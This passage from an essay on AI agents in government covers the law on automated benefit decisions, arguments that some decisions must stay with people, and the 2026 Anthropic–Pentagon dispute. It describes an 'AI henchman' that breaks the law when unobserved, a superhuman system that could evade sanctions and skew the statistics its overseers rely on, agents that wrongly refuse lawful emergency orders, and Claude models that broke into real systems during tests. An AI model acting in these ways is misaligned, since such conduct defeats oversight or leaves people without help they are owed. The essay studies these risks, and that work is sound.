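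Agencies can waive some of these practices, and a later administration can withdraw the memo as easily as the current one withdrew the previous memo. Caputo would therefore put such requirements into administrative law, so that courts could enforce them. The memo also doesn't govern the states, which run many benefit programs. The Constitution gives some claimants firmer protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a chance to be heard before the state ends payments they live on.

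Australian courts have had to consider what counts as a government decision in the first place. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter, generated from a template, that appeared to accept about 839,000 Australian dollars as settlement of his tax debt, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal judges held that the letter recorded no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third judge objected that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with how governments now make decisions.

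The majority's reasoning creates problems for the use of AI agents. If a decision needs a human mental process, an agency might disown a favourable letter from its own AI agent, and someone who received an unfavourable one might have no "decision" to challenge. Australia's social security law largely avoids this because it lets the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the department's own. Other statutes contain similar clauses, but not all do. In 2023, a royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income averaging to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients, recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions. The government began consulting on one the next year. From 10 December 2026, bodies covered by the Privacy Act must at least disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for significant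 decisions.

### One suspended benefit under each set of rules

Suppose the woman with the late wages lived under each of these systems in turn, and an AI agent stopped her benefit without any official looking at the case.

| Rules | Could the agent do this alone? | What she would be owed |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Only if a law authorises it | The safeguards in that law, and information about how the system reached its result |
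| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if the GDPR permits it and a trained person can stop the agent | Notice that the agency used AI |
| United Kingdom | Generally yes, with stricter rules if it used sensitive data | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
| Canada, for a federal benefit | Yes at the two lower impact levels, no at the two higher ones | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision |
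| United States | For welfare she lives on, not before she has had a chance to be heard | For a federal benefit, also human oversight and usually an appeal to a person |
| Australia, for social security | Yes, as a decision of the department | Review inside the department, then by a tribunal |

The American hearing is the protection most likely to keep her rent paid, because it comes before the payments stop. If they stop and she is evicted as a result, restoring them later may not reverse the eviction. The British data protection safeguards apply after the agency has made its decision, and they do not oblige it to keep paying in the meantime. In Canada the result could depend on how officials fill in the assessment.

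All these rules focus on a decision, but the steps an agent takes beforehand can also do harm. If it writes to the woman's landlord, the landlord might act on that letter even if the agency later restores every euro. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations which misidentify the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. An agency would have to check which of the agent's steps significantly affect her. A query to her bank could also unintentionally trigger the stricter British rules by bringing in sensitive data, since payments to a clinic may reveal an illness.

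These limits are weakest for surveillance. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, and a separate directive governs police work. The AI Act exempts systems used only for national security, and the American memo excludes national security systems. Britain's rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply only to decisions with an adverse effect, and its intelligence services have separate rules. The woman who loses her housing benefit would therefore usually have more legal protection against an AI agent than someone a security service's AI agent put under surveillance.

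## The case that some decisions must stay with people

Most legal rules on automated decisions let a government automate them if it adds enough safeguards. Some scholars argue that for certain decisions, no safeguard or level of accuracy would be enough. In their view, the right to bind other people depends on having a person who makes the decision and whom others can hold accountable for it, so an AI agent could lack that right even if it decided every case correctly.

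Knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone authority, as in the case of the retired tax inspector. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", and Rost (2026) applies the phrase to AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

An argument that some decisions must stay with people has to hold even if the AI system never makes a mistake. Many familiar complaints about government software, such as bias and careless errors, don't meet this standard because a better system would remove the problem.

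### The Non-Delegable Core

Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, gave the position its current name. The core consists of governing functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable AI becomes. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea and put a decision in the core if it does any of the following:

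- determines fundamental rights
- uses coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Engin and colleagues start from the chain that connects a decision to the public. Voters elect a parliament, parliament holds a minister to account, and the minister answers for the officials. Auditors can inspect an AI system's records and test its results, but they can't punish it or make it bear responsibility, so if the chain ends in such a system, nobody answers for the decision. They conclude that a person must be involved in making the decision, and that checking the results later isn't enough.

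In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers lack compassion and wisdom, so they should never make certain decisions. A machine that reliably acted with both would weaken his argument. Engin and colleagues leave open whether human judgement is better, so a wiser machine would not affect their argument.

They also describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which better AI makes delegation more tempting without weakening the case against it. Suppose an official reviews an agent's proposals to stop benefits. While the agent is mediocre, she often overrules it and is usually right. After several upgrades, she is wrong in 99 of every 100 cases in which she overrules it. A sensible official would stop overruling the agent, and her manager would wonder why the agency still pays her to read the files. Yet she is there because somebody must answer for the decision,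 and that reason is as strong as before.

An official's skill may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people learn to judge cases by handling them, so an official who hands more work to AI gets less of the practice she needs to catch errors.

Engin and colleagues use Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, as an example because the government gradually removed human review and hundreds of thousands of debts later proved unlawful. But Robodebt used crude income averaging, so it is better evidence that governments drop human review to save effort than that they drop it because a system is excellent.

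Even Caputo, who favours delegation within legal limits, suggests that people may need to keep a significant role in setting critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous military AI.

### Reasons from someone who understands them

Language models can now write the reasons for a decision without taking up an official's time. Nevada's employment agency planned to use a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check each draft and sign or revise it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, worries that a hurried referee might miss errors, and also argues that the person with the power to decide must do the thinking.

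He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge and land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The law required the minister to consider the public's representations, and the minister relied on a summary. The judges held that staff could help him learn what the representations contained, but that he had to judge their worth himself. A referee who reads only an AI system's summary of an appeal has arguably made the same mistake.

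Pasquale also argues that an AI system has no felt experience of the hardship a refusal can cause. Whether that will stay true of all AI is disputed, but the argument from *Tickner* doesn't depend on it, because if the law gives a duty to a particular person, no other person or AI can carry it out, however much they understand.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a correct decision can still wrong the person it concerns. In her view, someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what this means for a human life and who communicates the decision, even if the sentence is correct. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and considers it a form of respect, distinct from accountability for errors. She adds that people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop exercising moral judgement and responsibility for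 their society.

Both arguments hold even against a perfect agent, but they also hold against much of what governments do now. An official who signs 200 refusals a day without reading them takes no more moral responsibility for them than software would. On this view, the state owes people an attentive official, which is much more expensive than a human signature. Pasquale accepts the cost, at least for ministers, and says that if a minister has too many cases to consider, the state should appoint more ministers or let parliament give the duty to more people.

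### Rule by systems that people can't follow

The philosopher John Danaher is concerned more with whether the public can follow and take part in decisions than with who makes them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure what people can do and understand. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both.

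Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room. Workers know this is done to save space, but they can't find a book without directions from the software. He fears that public decision-making could likewise begin with simple systems and end with ones that nobody can follow.

Danaher argues that someone whom the state coerces must be able to examine and challenge the factors that the system uses, though not every line of its code. He therefore rejects the view that a taxpayer needs to know only that the system looks for likely tax evaders. He gives two answers to the claim that the programmers are the real rulers: they may not understand the system either, and rule by a small group of experts would also be hard to justify.

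He argues for much less than a ban. He accepts that algorithms could catch more tax evasion and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, so refusing to use them has a moral downside. His argument applies only to systems that are hard to understand, so it would not cover an agent that applied a short published rule to a payslip, provided the agent actually followed the rule.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron note in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that American legislatures give power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to complex problems. An agency that buys software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power.

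Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people went hours without food, medicine or a toilet. In court, officials admitted they didn't know how the algorithm worked. The agency and its partners also conceded that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them.

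A modern agent might well have noticed the missing foot. It could also restore some of the flexibility that fixed software removes. But if all the expertise belongs to the supplier, the legislature could fairly ask why the agency still holds the power. The remedy is to keep enough nurses who can assess patients and question the agent's results. Calo and Citron's argument is a strong reason to keep expertise in government, but it doesn't show that any decision must permanently stay with people. They themselves want agencies to choose technology that strengthens the agencies' expertise.

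Rost asks what happens when the agent understands its principal far better than the principal understands it. Central banks are an example of normal delegation to experts. Few legislators could run one, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor with help from their own economists, and eventually appoint someone else. If the bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still judge it by the inflation rate and replace the governor.

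Rost argues that all three checks would fail together for a vastly more capable AI system, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance. They couldn't follow its explanations, tell whether a bad result was its fault, or be sure that it couldn't evade a sanction. It might even shape the statistics by which they judged it. Publishing its reasoning would not help if no human could follow it. By contrast, the workings of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, are hidden because its developer claims them as a trade secret.

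Critics could call the result rigged, since Rost takes his standards from democratic theories that assume people can understand those who govern them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, and he accepts that some failures may reveal a gap in the theories. His argument is also about a future superintelligence, so it gives little reason to oppose an agent that adds up wages, which any caseworker could check. The argument matters soonest in fields such as secret surveillance, where outsiders already can't see the results. Rost suggests confining powerful systems to areas where people can judge outcomes.

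### Objections to the core

One objection is that people write the rules, so decisions under those rules are theirs. Engin and colleagues answer that core decisions are the ones that rules can't settle in advance. That answer is good where a case needs moral judgement, but weaker for coercion, because a fixed rule can fully determine a coercive act, such as deducting a court-ordered sum from someone's wages.

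Engin and colleagues argue that using an AI reviewer as the missing check only makes the chain longer, since the reviewer can't bear responsibility either. They still want automated monitoring that brings problems to people's attention, and a second system could be useful for that.

A more damaging objection is that large bureaucracies already make decisions that no single person makes. A tax office can send a million letters that nobody there has read. The legal scholar Aziz Huq adds that the state does many things without giving reasons, such as when police stop people in the street or the US Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) uses these examples to argue that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem.

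In the traditional arrangement that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister answers for every decision made under her authority. She sees almost none of those decisions, and if she can answer for a clerk she has never met, it isn't obvious why she can't answer for an AI agent. Those who want some decisions kept with people can reply that the clerk is also a responsible person, who may refuse an order, give evidence or lose the job. This difference is real, though it is small in an office where clerks follow a script. Accountability by itself therefore seems to require a named person who answers for the agent and can stop it. Requiring a person to take part in every decision needs a further argument, such as Pasquale's or Susienka's.

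Finally, a citizen may prefer a correct decision by a machine to a mistaken one by an official. If officials wrongly reject 10% of valid claims and a model rejects 5%, as assumed earlier, leaving the decision to officials would deny benefits to 5,000 more people for every 100,000 valid claims. Engin and colleagues concede that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve results.

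The state could respect claimants' preferences by letting them choose whether a person or an AI system decides their case. That might work for benefits, but in a custody case a parent and a child may disagree, and the state cannot ask a surveillance target without revealing the surveillance.

The agency could also let the agent approve claims alone and require an official to decide every proposed refusal. If the officials' errors were independent of the agent's, only about 500 of the 100,000 valid claims would still be refused, without anyone having to appeal. Officials would not check the agent's mistaken approvals, and they might just agree with its proposed refusals. Even so, the agency could keep people in charge of refusals without necessarily accepting the higher error rate.

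### A parking fine, a child's removal and wider surveillance

Three decisions show how well the four criteria work.

| Criterion | Parking fine | Taking a child from its parents | Widening surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Rarely | Yes, to family life | Yes, to privacy |
| Coercive power | Yes, but mild | Yes | Often later, through arrests or travel bans |
| Irreversible effects | Usually not, since the city can refund it | Often | Yes, since nobody can unread a message |
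| Judgement that nobody can specify in advance | Seldom | Yes | Yes, especially in setting the threshold |

The list's coercion criterion needs a minimum level of seriousness. Taken literally, it puts even a parking fine in the core, because the state will eventually take the money by force, and few people would accept that. Pasquale allows automation in simple cases with low stakes, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as the driver can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby. Engin and colleagues leave such boundaries for later work in each field. A city might let software issue the fine but require an official to decide whether to seize the car of someone who can't pay.

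Small decisions can also add up. If cameras sent most of a city's fines to one poor district, no single fine would look serious. Engin and colleagues cover this with an "aggregate" core, and their main example is content moderation on social media. This core requires somebody to watch the overall pattern and have the power to correct it, but it doesn't require a person in each decision.

Removing a child meets all four criteria, so a person should make that decision. It is harder to say where the decision begins. A screening score might lead an office to close a report of abuse without a visit. That uses no force, but the harm to the child may be permanent. Later, an agent that prepares the file could leave out a grandmother's offer to take the child in. The judge would then decide without knowing about the best alternative. A rule that covers only the removal order would not address either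 problem.

An AI agent should not choose between the stricter and the looser surveillance threshold, because that choice determines how much privacy everyone gives up for each extra spy found.

It is less clear whether a person must also approve every flag. A brief check of existing records affects privacy but may seem too slight an intrusion to require approval, whereas the criteria plainly require a person's approval before the agent opens anyone's private messages. Even at the looser setting, a national security service could afford the roughly 126 analysts needed to review every flag.

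### What the public accepts

People seem to treat delegation as several separate questions rather than a single yes-or-no choice. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI agent should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how far the agent should lead, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Trust, financial benefit, and the value they placed on doing an activity themselves all affected their answers.

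The study covered everyday life and work, where people delegate their own affairs. It doesn't show whether they would accept an agent that stops a neighbour's benefit payments. A survey on that question would have to specify the decision, the error rates and the right of appeal, because people asked only "Should AI decide benefit claims?" could picture either a quick approval or an unexplained refusal.

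Explanations probably matter as well. Abiri's case for plain-language letters draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them. Abiri treats legitimacy as the public's belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, so surveys can help measure it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt object to equating legitimacy with public acceptance, and judge it instead by consent, public reasons and democratic authorisation. In their view, a popular system could still be illegitimate, so a survey can't settle whether a decision belongs in the core.

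Governments have endorsed a milder version of the idea. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as supporters of human review of important automated decisions, in which the reviewer has the final say. Huq (2020) found in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. Review after a decision also gives people less than Engin and colleagues demand, because the AI agent may already have acted, for example by stopping a payment. The UAE plans to move half of its government to AI agents, which will soon test its support for human review.

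## Whether an AI official should obey, follow the law or refuse

A government that leaves its most serious decisions to people may still use AI agents to carry out those decisions. It then has to decide what an agent should do when someone in authority gives it a wrongful order.

Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, received such an order in September 1972. John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave him a list of several hundred staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in his safe and did nothing with it until the following year, when he handed it to a congressional committee.

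### Why it matters that officials can refuse

Leaders who abuse the state have usually needed many people to do the work, and some of those people refuse, leak or delay. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, gives examples in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. About 1% of East Germans served as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff, and the Soviet KGB was purged several times to keep it loyal.

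*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about democracies. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. Replacing them with loyal AI agents would remove much of that protection.

An abuse is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If 1,000 officials take part and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks is about one in 23,000. If AI agents do the work and only ten officials know about it, that chance rises to about 90%. Real officials influence and frighten one another, so large groups keep secrets more often than this rough calculation suggests, though still less easily than small ones.

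People can't be relied on to refuse. East Germany found people willing to inform, and human agents in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment sometimes cheated when told to. But an abuse that needs thousands of people can fail even if most of them comply, because one person with evidence may be enough to expose it.

### Three designs for an AI official

Barak asks readers to imagine that AI agents have replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-aligned agent might not be able to tell that someone had picked its target for political reasons, because it may have only the case file to go on. A human auditor reads the news outside work and may notice that her cases are all critics of the president.

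An AI agent could be designed to obey every order from an authorised official, leaving courts, inspectors and voters to deal with any abuse. Supporters can argue that voters elect the government, not the software. A civil servant who quietly stalls a policy because she dislikes it frustrates the people who voted for it, and an agent that did this in every office could stop an elected government from governing. But most democracies don't demand complete obedience even from their soldiers, who are supposed to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

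O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, an agent that works loyally for its principal but refuses to break a defined body of law, even when ordered to. They care most about constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules about injuring others, and don't insist that the agent follow every law. They think the case for such agents is strongest where they exercise government power.

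They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so the police won't stop the car. It would have no selfish reason to testify against its principal for a lighter sentence, and its principal might be able to erase its memory.

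Human officials who break the law can face prison or a lawsuit, although immunities protect them from many suits. These penalties don't deter an AI agent, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents to follow the law. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it does so before taking a sensitive government role. Courts could also cancel official directives issued by an agent that wasn't designed to follow the law.

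The last design is an agent with its own values, which may refuse an order that is lawful but wrong. Its defenders can point out that governments have done terrible things under valid laws, and that people have admired officials who refused to take part. Anthropic partly favors this design in its published constitution for its Claude models, where it asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

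O'Keefe and colleagues object that the developer usually picks these values. They cite the early 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make its pictures more varied. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that obeying the law is always enough, or that agents should do no moral reasoning.

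### The tax order under each design

Suppose the head of a tax agency wants to audit 2,000 people who donated to the opposition. The three designs behave differently depending on how the order arrives.

| Order | Full obedience | Law-following AI | Agent with its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Audit these 2,000 people because they fund the opposition" | Audits them | Refuses | Refuses |
| Each agent gets one name and a real oddity in that person's tax return | Audits them | Audits them | Probably audits them |
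| A new law requires yearly audits of everyone who works for a campaign group | Audits them | Audits them, unless it judges the law unconstitutional | May refuse |

The open order is the easiest case. Since 1998, American law has barred the president and White House staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular person, and tax officials must report any such request. An agent that followed this law would have acted much as Walters did.

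None of the designs works well when the agency's head splits the order among many agents. Suppose the agency normally audits one taxpayer in 200. About 100 of the opposition's 20,000 donors would then be audited in an ordinary year. Under the order, 2,000 are, 20 times the normal rate. But many tax returns contain something odd, so each agent sees a reasonable case for an audit. Walters knew what he was being asked to do partly because he had the whole list.

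The motive also complicates the legal question. Auditing someone with odd deductions is lawful, but these audits are wrongful because of the agency head's reasons for choosing the names. Many laws depend on a person's state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues list how to apply such laws to an AI agent as an unsolved problem.

Giving each agent more context would help a little. An agent that could see all the agency's audits might notice the pattern, but it would also need data on whom each taxpayer supports, which most people wouldn't want a tax agency's software to hold. It could also be wrong, since an honest campaign against a tax shelter that rich donors happen to use would look much the same. A better safeguard would be an independent inspector who compared the audit list with public donation records and could ask officials how they chose the names.

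### What makes law-following difficult

Much of the law is unsettled. If an agent relied on its own reading, it might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares and then act on it in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance that a judge takes bribes or that the president will pardon everyone involved. But many rules that bind the government never come before a court, so an agent would have few rulings on them to learn from. This is likely to be a common problem in secret surveillance, where the people affected seldom know enough to sue.

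Someone also has to interpret the law while the agent is working. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this for the executive branch, under authority from the president. If an agent had to accept the office's opinions, a president who wanted the audits would need only a few cooperative lawyers to declare them legal. But an agent that could reject those opinions could overrule an elected president on what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require that.

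Relying on judges creates a different danger. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every law-following agent in the government, that judge would have enormous power, and officials and campaigners would have strong reasons to pressure the court. Even honest judges would spread their personal legal philosophies much further than they can now. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that people must remain part of the legal system even if AI systems are bound to follow the law, because the law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism.

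An agent that reliably follows the law will also follow bad laws. In the case in the table's third row, human auditors might resign, work slowly or talk to journalists until the legislature changed its mind. Legislators sometimes write broad rules because they expect officials to overlook small breaches, and agents might enforce those rules against everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they don't think an agent should always refuse an act that might be illegal.

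A wrong refusal can be dangerous too. Suppose a river floods at night and an official tells an agent to get the phone locations of people trapped in their homes. Privacy law normally requires a court order but makes an exception for emergencies. If the agent overlooks the exception and refuses, people may drown. When a human official makes that mistake, a colleague can step in, but if all the agents run the same model, they may all refuse.

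A refusal would do less harm if the agent passed the task to a person, explained its objection and didn't try to obstruct that person. In the flood, this might cause a few minutes' delay. The agency's head would have to find people willing to do the political audits, which would bring back some of the protection that existed in 1972. But the agency would have to keep enough trained staff to take over. A dishonest leader would also want agents that didn't refuse, so the handover would protect taxpayers only if that leader couldn't change the agents alone.

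That problem applies to all three designs. Whoever controls the training or the instructions decides when an agent refuses, and a change to either can take effect in every office at once. Barak fears a bureaucracy loyal to whoever has that control. This could be a few leaders or the company that supplies the model. A dispute in 2026 showed how badly governments and suppliers can disagree about that control.

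### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 to give the Pentagon access to Claude. According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, Anthropic was for a time the only leading AI company whose services could run on classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. The dispute didn't involve an AI agent refusing an order, but it raised the same question of who may limit what a state does with AI.

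Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave his reasons in a statement that Ben Thompson quotes in *Anthropic and Alignment*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but he worried that AI could combine the data the government already buys about Americans into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that any such surveillance that is legal is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

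His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. As far as Anthropic knew, neither limit had delayed the military's use of Claude.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals ruling, says Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. The company refused on the 26th.

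NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon's supporters were more worried about depending on a supplier's approval. Thompson cites a Semafor report that an Anthropic official had discussed the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with an executive at Palantir, a defence software company. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected to the operation.

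On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave existing users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Hegseth also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Thompson pointed out that this seemed to exceed Hegseth's legal powers, and that a full ban could have cut the company off from the cloud providers it depends on.

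OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Barak writes that the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, including by analyzing purchased data about people in the United States, and prohibits using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, for the time being. The company can also build in its own safeguards and have its engineers on site.

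On that account, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it had rejected from Anthropic. How similar they are depends on the contract's wording and on who interprets it. Barak thinks people paid too much attention to the wording and that it matters more whether OpenAI can monitor how the Pentagon uses its models. He adds that the safeguards needn't be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because it involves so many people. They might still miss surveillance of a few people targeted for political reasons.

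Anthropic took the dispute to two courts because the government had designated the company under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to pause the separate designation |
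| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled against the government |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the separate designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Federal appeals court in Washington | Received Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to allow the two uses. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated both the company's constitutional rights and federal law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of the government's evidence "slim."

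The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, add that the majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

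The two judges in the majority had raised concerns about the model at the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These are serious concerns about using AI in the military, but they apply to every company's models. The judges also mentioned the government's lack of trust in the supplier, which better explains why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

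Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also says it never received the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases.

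### Whether a company should set the limits

The courts have ruled on whether the government could lawfully punish Anthropic, which is a narrower question than whether a company should limit what the state does with AI. Thompson argues that companies shouldn't, because laws passed by an elected Congress should decide what the military may do. Nobody elected Amodei, and the public can't remove him.

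Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argues that limits which sound simple soon require political judgements. A contract might allow autonomous weapons only for defence, but someone would have to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Luckey thinks elected leaders should decide that. Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, Thayer argues, but the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

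The argument is even stronger for civilian agencies. If one company's model ran the whole tax agency and refused certain kinds of audit, the company's executives would in effect be setting national tax policy.

Thompson's main argument starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson says, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it independently, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He says he doesn't want the company destroyed. He may be right about how governments behave, but that doesn't show that they are justified, and his argument would apply just as well to a government that wanted AI for political audits.

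On the other side, "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date or when the government's own lawyers interpret it. Amodei's example of bought data is a good one because the purchases are legal, though many Americans would object to them. A company that declines to sell something also has less power than its critics suggest if the government can buy it elsewhere. Thompson accepts that one could see replacing Anthropic with another supplier as the proper outcome.

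The government did much more than change suppliers. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI companies, opposed the designation because it could let the government dictate how private companies operate. A person can consistently want the state to regulate AI companies through legislation and object when a minister punishes a company for refusing a contract term. A supplier that expects such punishment will probably stop asking for limits, and its engineers may become less willing to report misuse.

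Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) that neither side should be relied on to protect the public interest. If the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, they write, it should pass laws against them. If people are also uncomfortable with how the government treated Anthropic, they should strengthen the legal protections for companies that sell to it. Thompson, who shares the worry about surveillance, also wants new laws and stronger oversight. Legislation is the most democratic answer, but it is slow. The House's 2024 bill against buying data without a warrant, for example, still hasn't become law.

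In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats the dispute as an early warning of a larger problem. He asks whether AI should be aligned to the company that made it, the person using it, the government or its own values. He considers mass surveillance only about the tenth most frightening thing a government could do with control over AI. He also finds complete control by companies as unacceptable as complete control by governments. He thinks the only lasting answer is a political norm like the post-1945 taboo on using nuclear weapons, backed by competition among several centres of power.

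A norm of that kind would be harder to maintain for AI officials. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, whereas a government could direct tax audits at its opponents for years without anyone outside the agency noticing. Competition among AI suppliers prevents one company's executives from holding a veto over the state, but it also lets a government look for the supplier with the fewest objections.

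A law requiring every supplier's agents to refuse the same core of illegal orders would make it harder to shop around for a supplier whose agents will obey such orders. Ideally, no single official or company could change what the agents refuse without telling the legislature. Even then, someone outside the tax agency would have to check its audits for political bias, because each agent could follow the law and still help carry out an unlawful plan.

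## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

A legislature can decide which orders an AI agent must refuse, but it needs evidence that the agent will refuse them. An agent stays within its authority if it uses only the powers its principal gave it, even when a forbidden step would finish the job sooner. Researchers have studied this in a simulated government and in tests of rule-following. More evidence came in 2026, when several Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

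### A simulated government

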